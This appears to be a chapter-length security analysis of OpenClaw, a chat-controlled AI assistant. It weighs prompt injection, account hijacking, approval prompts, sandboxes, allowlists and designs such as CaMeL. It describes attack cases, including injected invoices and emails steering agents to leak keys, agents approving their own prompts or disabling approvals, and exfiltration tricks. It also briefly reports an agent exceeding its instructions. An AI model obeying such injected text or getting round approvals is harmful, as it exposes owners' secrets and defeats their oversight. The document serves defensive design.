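An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this to the 0.41% from Anthropic's coding tests and to the LivePI email rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

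| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Hu and colleagues apply the same formula to an assistant's ordinary work. If 5% of tasks end unsafely, the chance of at least one unsafe result in 50 tasks is over 92%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. If a model reliably ignores a certain text, sending that text a hundred times achieves nothing. Suppose one assistant in ten is vulnerable to an attack, with a success rate of 5%, and the other nine are immune. The average success rate is then 0.5%. After 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, but the formula with p = 0.5% gives 39%. Whenever success rates vary between targets, using the average overstates the risk to a randomly chosen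 target.

Other kinds of dependence can help either the attacker or the owner. An attacker who learns from failures may do better with each attempt, as Walsh did once he could read the logs. An owner who sees a dozen strange emails in the morning summary may block the sender or disconnect the mailbox.

Whether the results are independent matters much less to someone who attacks many owners at once. If an attacker emails 10,000 assistants and each has a 0.41% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.0041 = 41 either way. Dependence affects only how far the actual number is likely to be from 41. Mass emailing can therefore be worthwhile even at a rate that would reassure a single owner, since the attacker doesn't care which assistants obey.

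### From injection to takeover and back

An injection can let an attacker take over an account. An assistant with an unrestricted shell can read its own channel credentials, and an attacker can use injected text to get it to send them to an outside address. This is most serious if the assistant runs on the owner's WhatsApp number, or if it can read a device-linking credential like the Signal one that Rekt described. One successful injection could leak these credentials even if the assistant's gateway wasn't exposed. After linking a device to the owner's account, the attacker could send the assistant orders that appear to come from the owner.

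A hijacked account can also help an attacker carry out prompt injection. The WhatsApp scams that spread through voting links and fake photo pages give attackers the accounts of many people who don't have an assistant but know someone who does. An assistant's owner is more likely to trust a contact card from a friend's account than one from a stranger, and to pass it on to the assistant. If the friend is on the sender allowlist, the attacker can message the assistant directly.

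A manipulated assistant can spread the attack further. In a lab test described in Kahadze's *OpenClaw at Work*, a malicious web page got OpenClaw to read local documents and send unauthorized messages. The messages went only to test inboxes, but a real assistant would send them from accounts that the recipients know. Varonis warns that a compromised agent can send phishing emails from a trusted company account. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists spread from user to user as a risk but doesn't test it. Each step of such an attack has worked in at least one demonstration or real scam, but none of these sources describes a complete attack from one owner's assistant to another's.

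### Whether injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers close prompt injection reports that don't also show a bypass of another security boundary. They already assume that attackers can manipulate the model, so they learn nothing new from another demonstration. A practical argument for the rule is that developers can fix a faulty sender check but can't release an update that makes every language model immune to injection. Even veganmosfet, whose email ran code on an owner's computer, wrote that the software "behaves as expected, designed and documented".

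Critics, including McCauley and colleagues, blame the design itself. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* objects that OpenClaw processes outside content in the same context as the owner's instructions, and reports that the researchers saw no guardrails against indirect injection in their tests. The claim about guardrails is too strong for later versions, since both Walsh and veganmosfet document the markers and warnings. But outside content still shares a context with the owner's instructions, because the markers are part of the same text.

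The disagreement stems largely from the default settings. The developers count an injection as a vulnerability only if it gets past some other boundary, but a default installation runs commands on the host computer with no sandbox and no approval. An injected command to read the owner's keys therefore has almost nothing to bypass, and the developers would close the report. On an installation with a sandbox, the same theft might require escaping the sandbox, which they would treat as a flaw. The rule is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it tends to exclude the attacks most likely to succeed on a default installation from the software's list of vulnerabilities.

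Imperva's contact cards don't fit the rule well. They bypassed no login or sandbox, yet the developers changed the code. The program had presented a contact's name as part of the owner's message, and the developers could correct that mistake without a better model. OpenClaw made similar mistakes when it gave group messages the owner's role and when it copied suspicious emails into memory without their warnings. It would make sense to treat any such loss of information about a text's source as a vulnerability in its own right. A model that obeys correctly labeled text is a different problem, and the developers are right that a patch can't fix it.

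Google accepted SafeBreach's report through its bug bounty program, although the attack consisted mainly of persuading the model. Google controls both Gemini and the app around it, so it could improve the classifier that screens incoming content. OpenClaw's developers, by contrast, have to support whichever model the owner chooses, and models vary in how well they resist injection. Claude Opus 4.6 followed one of the 150 written injections in LivePI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 31.

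## Confirmation prompts and what an approval proves

An approval justifies an action only if the person had the right to give it, the action that runs is the one they approved, and they understood what it would do. A person can approve a prompt even when any of these conditions isn't met. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, the right person answered but couldn't fully understand the prompt, because part of it was in a language they didn't know.

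### The same prompt with two attackers

Suppose Ines changes her settings so that OpenClaw asks her in her WhatsApp chat before running any command that isn't on its allowlist. An instruction in a supplier's invoice gets the model to request a command that would upload her service keys to an unknown server. Ines refuses because she had only asked for bookkeeping. The injector, who planted the instruction, can't see or answer the prompt.

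This works only if the agent can't answer for her. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes browser agents that follow instructions on a web page to press the approval button, so no human sees the consent screen. On Macs, OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of some of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, this doesn't cover browser automation or other companies' automation software.

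Suppose an attacker has linked a browser to Ines's WhatsApp account and asks for the same keys. The prompt appears in the attacker's browser as well as on her phone, and the attacker approves it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* confirms that, by default, a request can be approved from the chat where it was made, as long as the sender is allowed to give commands there. Ines's number has that permission.

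An approval is almost no evidence that Ines is in control, because whoever gave the order, whether Ines or a thief, will nearly always approve it. The approval therefore barely changes the odds of a hijack.

The attacker can also choose "always allow", which lets the same command run again without a prompt, even after Ines removes the attacker's device. OpenClaw also lets an authorized sender ask for a single task to run without prompts. A stricter policy stored on the host computer normally overrides that request, so an owner who wants prompts should set them there too.

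Other products have the same weakness. According to the community guide *Auto Mode*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can forward its confirmation prompts to Telegram or Discord, where the user replies yes or no.

### Asking by another route

Out-of-band confirmation uses a route that the attacker doesn't control. Whether a route qualifies depends on how the attacker took over the account.

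| Where the owner confirms | Attacker linked a device to the chat account | SIM swap | Stolen, unlocked phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chat | Attacker can answer | Attacker can answer after moving the account | Thief can answer |
| Second chat app on the same phone | Attacker can't answer unless they have linked a device there too | Attacker may be able to move that account as well, unless a PIN or password blocks it | Thief can answer unless the app has its own lock |
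| SMS code | Attacker can't read it but might trick the owner into revealing it | Attacker receives it | Thief can read it |
| Prompt on the computer | Attacker can't answer | Attacker can't answer | Thief can't answer unless the phone can control the computer |
| Passkey on the phone | Attacker can't use it | Attacker can't use it | Thief needs the owner's face, fingerprint or screen PIN |
| Separate hardware key | Attacker can't use it | Attacker can't use it | Thief can't use it without taking the key too |

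Asking for approval in a second chat app is a sensible defense against device linking, but it does little if someone takes the phone. A prompt on the computer resists all three attacks, but the owner can't answer it while away from the computer. Passkeys and hardware keys give the best evidence of who agreed, but they don't show what that person read, because a passkey dialog normally names the website, not the command. To link the approval to a specific command, the gateway would have to display that command and accept the key's signature for that request alone. OpenClaw's pages on approvals describe chat replies, a browser page and official apps, but not passkeys.

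In NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, the owner can send orders over Telegram but has to approve connections to unlisted servers in a terminal window. Someone who hijacks the Telegram account therefore can't approve a new connection. They could still ask for a file in the chat, because the reply would travel over the existing Telegram connection.

OpenClaw can forward confirmation prompts to a second chat app, and users can also answer them in its official phone apps. But the gateway keeps the first answer from any permitted route. If the hijacker answers in WhatsApp first, Ines's phone app only shows her the decision. Adding a safer route gives her little protection unless she also disables approvals from the WhatsApp chat. On Telegram and Discord, only listed approvers can answer, and the person making a request doesn't have to be one of them, so an owner could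 give orders from one account and approve them from another.

OpenClaw never sends approval requests for scheduled jobs to a chat, because the same prompt would reappear at every run. As a side effect, a hijacker who creates a scheduled job can't approve its commands from the hijacked chat. If no approval app or browser page is connected, the gateway refuses the command immediately.

### When the second factor fails with the first

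It is tempting to multiply the chance of losing the account by the chance of losing the second factor, but this works only if the two are independent. The following probabilities are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes over Ines's WhatsApp account and a 1% chance that someone gets access to her text messages. If these events were independent, the chance of both would be

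0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. An SMS code would look like excellent protection.

But some methods of taking over the account also give the attacker her text messages. Suppose 60% of takeovers involve device linking, 25% a SIM swap and 15% a stolen, unlocked phone. Linking doesn't give the attacker the SMS codes, but the other two methods do. If an attacker has taken over the account, the chance that they can also read the codes is

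0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.40.

The yearly chance of losing both is then 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, or one in 250. This is 40 times the first estimate, although the chance of losing each one hasn't changed. The SMS code still blocks 60% of takeovers.

Suppose Ines uses a hardware key instead, and a phone thief also gets the key one time in ten. The chance that a hijacker has the key is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, and the yearly chance of losing both is about one in 6,700. These figures assume that Ines refuses every request she didn't make.

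### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and its arguments, the working folder, the environment settings (values that programs read when they start) and the program file that will run, so that the agent can't use an approval for one command to run another. If the command runs a script, the gateway also tries to record the script's contents, and it refuses to run a script that has changed since the approval. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, the gateway also refuses a command when it can't make the required link to specific files.

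"Always allow" covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. Before version 2026.8.1, it wasn't tied to a folder, and upgrading disables those older permissions. By default, the permission lasts until the owner revokes it. For a scheduled job, it also ends if anyone makes a substantive change to the job.

These checks identify the command and some of its files, but they can't show everything a program will do. A script can load other code, and OpenClaw acknowledges that interpreters (programs that run scripts) and changing dependencies can behave in ways the approval doesn't cover. An approval tied to the exact text of an install command could still have let the harmful packages in LivePI's repository cases run their code.

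The comparison can also contain mistakes. OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.2, in which the approval check and the code that ran the command handled the names of environment settings differently. An attacker could add a setting that was missing from the approval but took effect when the command ran.

Command approvals also apply only to shell commands. They don't automatically cover other tools the agent uses to read a file or send a message, although plugins can ask for their own approvals. An owner who turns on command approvals may wrongly expect a prompt before every sensitive action.

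### Approving without the right to approve

GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026), an advisory from February, describes how a program could approve a command without having permission to do so. Programs that connect to the gateway need one permission to write messages and another to decide approval requests. The gateway checked the second permission when a program tried to approve a command directly. But a program that could only write messages could send the approval command as a chat message, and the gateway would carry it out through an internal connection with greater privileges.

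Unlike an account hijack, this flaw fits Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy. The outside program had no right to approve, but the gateway did and used that right on the program's behalf. Version 2026.2.2 fixed the flaw. GitLab rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10, assuming that the attacker has high privileges. A later assessment in NIST's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, assumes low privileges. It also predicts no loss of confidentiality, which seems optimistic for a flaw that lets an attacker approve shell commands.

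A similar flaw on Discord let people who weren't on the list of approvers approve commands by typing a text command, according to OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* describes a worse flaw in versions before 2026.3.28, in which the agent could silently turn off approvals by changing a setting. An injector could have used this to avoid the prompt altogether. A hijacker doesn't need any of these flaws, because the owner's account can already approve commands.

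### Whether people read the prompt

Users of coding agents approve nearly all permission prompts. Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and by August the company was reporting 97%. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample of command-line sessions, and that 13.4% of sessions started with prompts turned off.

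These rates don't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, an attentive reviewer would approve 97% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to show people a request they should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behavior the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

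The testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own computers, where they have something to lose. That wouldn't by itself explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. But if hurried testers reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, part of the decline could have occurred because more of the remaining testers were hurried, not because testers grew tired. The testers were also coders, and the owner of a messaging-controlled assistant may see far fewer prompts and understand shell commands less well than they do.

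Research on browser warnings suggests the problem is older than AI agents. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, based on 25.4 million warnings, in which people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. It also cites a 2020 review that found that attention declined after two or three exposures.

Even an attentive person can misunderstand a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. People chose to report these problems, so the counts can't show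 how common each problem is.

Habit also changes the calculation for the hardware key. Let c be the chance that a hijacker controls the second factor, and a the chance that the owner approves the hijacker's request by mistake. The chance that the action goes ahead is

c + (1 − c) × a.

With c = 0.015 for the hardware key, the result is 1.5% if Ines never approves by mistake and about 21% if she does so one time in five. If she approves as often as the testers did (86.4%), the result is about 87%, and the key hardly helps. She would probably approve less often if a prompt arrived at three in the morning, but a hijacker who can read her chat could wait until she is giving orders herself.

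### The default without prompts

By default, OpenClaw still runs shell commands on the host computer without asking. In late November 2026, its documentation gave the default settings as "full", which permits any command, and "off", which disables ordinary prompts. The copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shipped with the program in May calls this combination "YOLO" mode and says it is the default. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* can cause confusion because it says commands are blocked by default, but it covers a different product based on OpenClaw.

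OpenClaw's developers call their default "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about user experience, and recommend stricter settings only for owners who need them. There is a good usability case for this default. People often give an assistant a task because they want to do something else, and a task that needs approval stops until they return. OpenClaw's command requests expire after 30 minutes by default, so an overnight task could fail at its first unfamiliar command. If owners approve almost every request, frequent prompts interrupt them a lot for little protection. Kiro users who tired of prompts often turned them off completely.

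OpenClaw's security guidance lists approvals, sandboxing, tool policy and allowlists as hard controls against prompt injection, and describes instructions to the model as soft guidance. Yet approvals and the sandbox are off by default, and an owner who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to turn them on.

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* also describes an intermediate "auto" mode, which runs allowlisted commands and sends many of the others to an automatic reviewer. The reviewer can allow a low-risk or medium-risk command once, refuse it, or ask a person. Claude Code now uses a similar mode by default in new terminal sessions, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

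This automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

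Automatic review can also make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts on each of several models. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. No attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded with automatic review, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the review to prevent.

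An automatic reviewer is less useful against a hijacker, because the hijacker writes the messages it checks for authorization. The March version of Anthropic's reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judged whether the user had authorized each action. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it treated something the user had said as broader approval than it was. A hijacker can give much clearer consent by ordering the exact action.

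Anthropic has since added rules that don't depend on consent in this way. Its reviewer should block commands that send secrets outside the user's trusted environment, even if the user asks for them. To send the secrets anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule could stop a hijacker from uploading Ines's keys if the hijacker can't change the mode by chat, but it might not stop the assistant from showing the keys in her own chat.

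Automatic review would be a better default for a new OpenClaw owner than no review. It would cause some delays and mistaken refusals, but it would add a check against injection without asking the owner to judge every command. It can't replace out-of-band approval for the few actions a hijacker could use to do the most damage.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

Digital Applied argues that an assistant should ask before taking an action that can't be undone. This is a good starting point, but it can be misleading for private data, because reading a file seems harmless when it changes nothing on the computer. The assistant should treat disclosing a secret as irreversible, since nobody can make an attacker forget Ines's keys once they appear in the attacker's browser.

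For Ines's assistant, that suggests requiring out-of-band confirmation before it displays keys or passwords, sends files to new recipients, makes payments or permanently deletes data. It should also ask before it adds someone to the sender allowlist, weakens its approval settings or creates a scheduled job, because a hijacker could use any of these to keep control after losing the account. It doesn't need to ask before searching for an invoice or drafting an email, and skipping those prompts would give Ines a reasonable chance of reading the rest.

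A summary of an action's effects is also much easier to judge than a shell command. OpenClaw lets the software requesting approval add one to the prompt. For an email, it can include the number of recipients and some of their addresses, and for a payment, the amount and the payee. OpenClaw never generates the summary from the command itself, so a prompt has one only if the software's developer provided it.

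People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to a series of small steps. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted a different approach, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

### Delaying an action so the owner can cancel it

An assistant could announce an action and carry it out later unless the owner cancels it, rather than waiting for a yes. This would suit a bank transfer or a large deletion, where an hour's delay rarely matters, but not a login code that expires in a minute.

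A delayed action goes ahead if nobody objects, whereas an OpenClaw approval request that nobody answers is normally refused. If the hijacker acts while Ines is asleep, a one-hour delay gives her no protection. A delay until the next morning might protect her, but only if the warning reaches her by a route the hijacker can't use. In WhatsApp, the hijacker could delete the warning before she saw it.

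Canceling should be much easier than approving. OpenClaw already recognizes stop phrases typed in the chat in several languages, and similar phrases could cancel a delayed action. The assistant can safely accept a cancellation even from a hijacked account, because the hijacker could only use it to interrupt Ines's work. If she cancels an action she never ordered, the assistant should also stop accepting new orders from that account until she confirms through another channel that she has regained control.

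## Limiting what the assistant can reach

Unlike an approval, a limit on access doesn't depend on somebody judging an action correctly at the right moment. If the assistant has no way to read Ines's SSH key, it can't reveal the key to anyone, no matter how clever the order is or which account it comes from.

### Whether identity should come first

OpenClaw's security guide orders its advice "identity first, scope next, model last". The reasoning is roughly that most failures start with a message from someone the owner never meant to serve, so the owner should first decide who may message the assistant. Some harmful text will reach the model anyway, so the owner should next limit where the assistant can act and what it can access. The model comes last because text can manipulate it, and the other controls should contain the damage when that happens.

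Against strangers, this order makes sense. A sender allowlist takes a minute to set up and costs the owner nothing in usefulness. But suppose S, H and I are the small yearly chances that a stranger, a hijacker and an injector get the assistant to do something harmful, and L is the typical loss. The expected yearly loss is about

(S + H + I) × L.

With invented values of 10%, 1% and 2%, the sum is 13%. A perfect sender allowlist removes the 10%, which is most of the risk and a good reason to start there, but it does nothing about the remaining 3%. Narrowing the assistant's access lowers L, and so reduces the loss from all three attackers. (A single L is a simplification, since the attackers can't all reach the same things.)

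The guide's examples also base an agent's access on who it serves. The sample personal agent has full access and no sandbox, the family agent is sandboxed and read-only, and the public agent has no file or shell access. The "secure baseline" that owners can copy into their settings restricts who can connect and send messages, but not which tools the agent can use. To make tools safer, the guide suggests sandboxing agents that serve people other than the owner. This is sensible as long as messages from the owner's account come from the owner, but an attacker who hijacks that account gets the agent with the most access.

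OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let someone into a system without establishing which actions they are authorized to take. The same is true of a valid phone number. The gateway should still check the sender first, so that it can reject a message before the model reads it. But an owner deciding how much access to grant should start by asking what they would be willing to let a thief do from that chat. OpenClaw's guide similarly recommends starting with "the smallest access that still works", which is hard to reconcile with a default that lets the assistant run any command.

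### A separate computer, account and browser

The guide recommends one owner per computer, or at least a separate operating system account for the gateway. A separate account stops the assistant from reading files that only the owner's account can read, such as the SSH keys in the owner's home folder. A separate computer also protects against mistakes in those file permissions.

Either one protects only what the owner keeps elsewhere. A Mac mini bought for the assistant protects little if the owner signs it in to the same email, cloud storage and password manager as their laptop.

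OpenClaw has its own browser profile, which starts without the owner's logins, so an attacker can act only on the sites where the owner has signed the assistant in. OpenClaw can also attach to a Chrome session that is already open. The guide says this mode is not safer, because the assistant can act as the owner wherever that session's profile has access. It also advises turning off browser sync and password managers in the assistant's profile, since either could add the owner's logins to it.

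### Sandboxes and folders

OpenClaw's sandbox is normally a Docker container, which has its own files but shares the host computer's core software. Sandboxed tools run inside the container, while the gateway stays on the host. The owner can hide the agent's working folder from the container, make it read-only or let commands change it. If Ines's SSH key is outside the container, a command that searches for it inside finds nothing, whether a hijacker sent the command or the assistant followed instructions hidden in an invoice.

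If the owner has not turned the sandbox on, commands whose location is chosen automatically run on the host, with no error to alert the owner. Commands set explicitly to run in the sandbox fail, which is safer. OpenClaw also has an "elevated" mode that runs commands outside the sandbox for listed senders. The guide warns against enabling it for strangers, but if the owner is on the list, someone who hijacks the owner's account can use it too. An owner who wants the sandbox to contain a hijacker has to turn this mode off.

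The container can have flaws too. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 advisories about it, including two critical and 14 high-severity ones. Before a fix in February, OpenClaw passed the sandbox's settings to Docker without checking them, so someone who could influence those settings could give the container control over the host. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues infer that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults, and that OpenClaw had nothing to stop a setting from switching it off.

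Shan and colleagues report that OpenClaw resisted only 17% of "sandbox escape" attempts on average. Their sandbox was a designated folder, and in the baseline runs the test environment logged commands that reached outside it but did not block them. The figure therefore shows that models are bad at respecting a boundary that no software enforces. It doesn't measure how often attackers escape from containers or virtual machines, which Shan and colleagues recommend.

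OpenClaw can also confine its tools for reading, writing and editing files to the working folder, but this limit doesn't cover the shell. Willison, a software developer who collects such cases on his blog, describes one in Antigravity, Google's coding program. Its file tools blocked access to a file of secret keys, so the model, following instructions hidden on a web page, printed the file with a shell command. A folder limit gives little protection unless the owner also removes the shell or puts it in a sandbox.

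### Fewer tools, and settings the agent can't change

The simplest way to limit an assistant is to remove tools. The guide's "hardened baseline" keeps the messaging tools but removes the shell, the file tools and automation. A hijacker could still make the assistant send messages, but couldn't make it search the disk.

The "cron" tool creates scheduled jobs, and the "gateway" tool changes settings. OpenClaw lets only the owner use them, but that doesn't stop someone who has hijacked the owner's account. The guide recommends denying both tools outright to any agent that handles untrusted content, which includes Ines's assistant because it reads her email. Denying them would also stop a hijacker from using them to arrange lasting access.

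*OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, May 2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) describes how a limit on settings failed. The gateway tool relied on a denylist, a list of settings that the agent could not change. The developers maintained the list by hand, and it fell behind as they added settings to the program. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore change settings for running commands, forwarding credentials, network traffic and the owner's policies, and the changes survived a restart.

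Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist, so the agent can now change only a few settings through this tool. The main advantage is that when a developer forgets to list a setting, the result is an inconvenience that somebody will report rather than a security hole that may go unnoticed. The February fix for the sandbox still depends partly on a denylist of sensitive folders, so developers have to keep that list complete.

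Only the owner could use the tool, but the developers still rated the flaw high severity because they don't treat the model as trusted. The new allowlist limits only this tool, not an unrestricted shell.

### Why reading a command doesn't reveal what it does

An owner who needs the shell can restrict it with a command allowlist. OpenClaw checked each command against its allowlist by analyzing the command's text. Suwansathit and colleagues found 77 advisories about this part of the program and traced a large group of them to the assumption that a command's text shows what will run.

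The assumption fails because the shell interprets the text again before running it. Developers patched three separate bypasses between February 22 and 24:

- The shell can join pieces of text that the checker had treated as separate, so a command that the checker never saw appears only at run time.
- Some programs contain many others and choose between them according to what follows the name. Approving the outer program could approve all of them.
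- Some programs accept shortened forms of their options. The checker blocked a dangerous option under its full name but not under a shorter one.

The developers fixed each of these, but a checker that imitates the shell has to match it in every detail, because an attacker needs only one difference. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend making the checker reason about what a command will do when it runs. They also mention the simpler alternative of starting the permitted program directly, with a fixed list of arguments and no shell. That seems better because it removes the differences between checker and shell instead of trying to predict them.

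Even a perfect checker can't make a powerful program safe. If the list permits Python, it permits almost anything that someone can write in Python. OpenClaw has a setting that requires approval when a command includes such code. For Ines, a small program that only publishes a page on her client's website would be a much better entry than a general tool for logging in to servers. A hijacker could use it to deface the site but not to copy the client's database.

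### Where data can go

Outbound network rules limit which addresses the assistant's programs can contact. They can prevent an injected instruction from making the assistant upload files to an unknown server. OpenClaw's browser blocks addresses on private networks by default, which protects devices such as a home router, and the owner can define exceptions. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend giving the sandbox no network connection unless a task needs one.

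The difficulty is choosing which addresses to trust. Willison describes several products whose lists let data out:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork permitted connections to Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026, researchers made it upload a user's files there with the attacker's account key, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.
- The email program Superhuman permitted images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. An injected email used this to submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form.
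- Salesforce's agent trusted a web address whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves in 2025 and received customer data.

These rules limited where data could be sent, but not whose account there could receive it. A rule that allows any account with a storage company is much weaker than one that allows only Ines's account with that company.

Attackers can also extract data without having the assistant upload anything. In July 2026, Willison described an attack on a Claude tool that could open only addresses it had already found, such as in search results or on pages it had fetched. The attacker's page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name, city and employer by following the matching links in order. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

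None of these rules stops the assistant from sending secrets through the chat, which is how Ines's hijacker received her keys. A filter could look for text that resembles a key, but the hijacker can ask for the key in pieces or in another notation. Keeping secrets where the assistant can't read them does work against a hijacker.

An attacker who injects a prompt can sometimes leak data through the assistant's replies too. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images stored on an outside server. When the user opened one, the request for the image sent data to that server. A chat app that automatically fetches link previews might leak data in a similar way.

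### Using a secret without reading it

A credential broker is a program that holds a secret and uses it on the assistant's behalf. To update the website, Ines's assistant would send the broker the new page and the name of the client's server. The broker would log in with the SSH key, upload the page and return the result. The key would never appear in the prompt, the transcript or a chat reply.

A hijacker could still change the website, but couldn't copy the key and use it from another computer. The hijacker would lose access once Ines removed their device from her account. In the hijack described earlier, the stolen keys kept working until somebody replaced them.

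A broker can also apply rules that a network filter can't, such as allowing uploads only to one folder or payments only up to a certain amount. It has to run on another computer, or at least under another user account, so that the assistant can't read the secret from the broker's files. It must also refuse requests that would create new credentials. A broker for a mailbox needs particular care because many websites send password resets by email, and someone who can read those messages may be able to get into the accounts without the passwords.

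OpenClaw's SecretRef feature replaces a secret in the settings file with a reference to where the secret is stored, which makes the secret less likely to end up in a prompt or a shared settings file. If the assistant's shell can open that location, as it often can when everything runs under one account, the assistant can still read the secret and SecretRef isn't acting as a broker. For secrets that coding agents have to see, Willison recommends using test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

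### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Willison argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable defense, because an attacker will eventually find the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses. He considers the ability to send data out the easiest to remove, although the cases he has collected show how often developers have tried this and failed.

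Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes things or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability, so the rule also covers attacks that delete files or spend money. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, and as a supplement to giving agents as little access as possible.

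The rule is hard to follow for Ines's bookkeeping, because her assistant reads invoices from outside (A), has access to her accounts (B) and adds entries to them (C). She must either approve the entries or divide the work. OpenClaw's guide suggests dividing it by having a reader agent without tools summarize untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. This helps, but the summary can still include a false claim or even an instruction from that content. Memory causes a similar problem, because the rule applies to one session and OpenClaw's notes carry text from one session into the next.

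Meta's rule can approve a design that is unsafe if the user's account is hijacked. Meta says an assistant may have access to private data (B) and the power to act (C) if it accepts only trustworthy inputs, such as email from close friends. An assistant that takes orders only from Ines's number appears to qualify, but a hijacker who controls that number can use the assistant to reach her private data and act on it.

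The rule becomes more useful if the owner's chat channel counts as an untrustworthy input. The assistant then always has property A, so in response to a chat message it can read private data or act on the outside world, but it can't do both without supervision through a channel other than the chat. Replies in the chat would also have to count as property C, which would rule out even sending Ines an invoice. Few owners would accept this restriction for all their data, but they might accept it for passwords and tax records.

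### Separating the plan from the data

Other designs let an agent have all three properties but prevent untrusted text from choosing its actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values such as an amount or a date. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against a policy before every tool call.

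If Ines asks the assistant to enter an invoice, the plan contains steps for reading the invoice and adding an entry. An instruction in the small print can't add a step that uploads her keys, because the planning model never receives it. The invoice could still supply a false amount or bank account, and the policy would have to catch that.

In its June 2025 version, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection, with a security guarantee. The same kind of agent without the protection completed 84%. The approach is harder to apply when an agent must see each result before deciding what to do next. In January 2026, Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted it to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen. Their planner wrote out possible branches in advance, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could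 still steer the agent into the wrong branch by changing what was on the screen. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) adds that CaMeL concentrates on the model and its tools and covers less of the surrounding policies that determine what finally runs.

OpenClaw used to store messages between agent sessions as if a user had written them. It now records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the program itself. Suwansathit and colleagues propose extending such labels to all text that enters the prompt, so that the program can use an instruction's origin to decide whether to permit a tool call.

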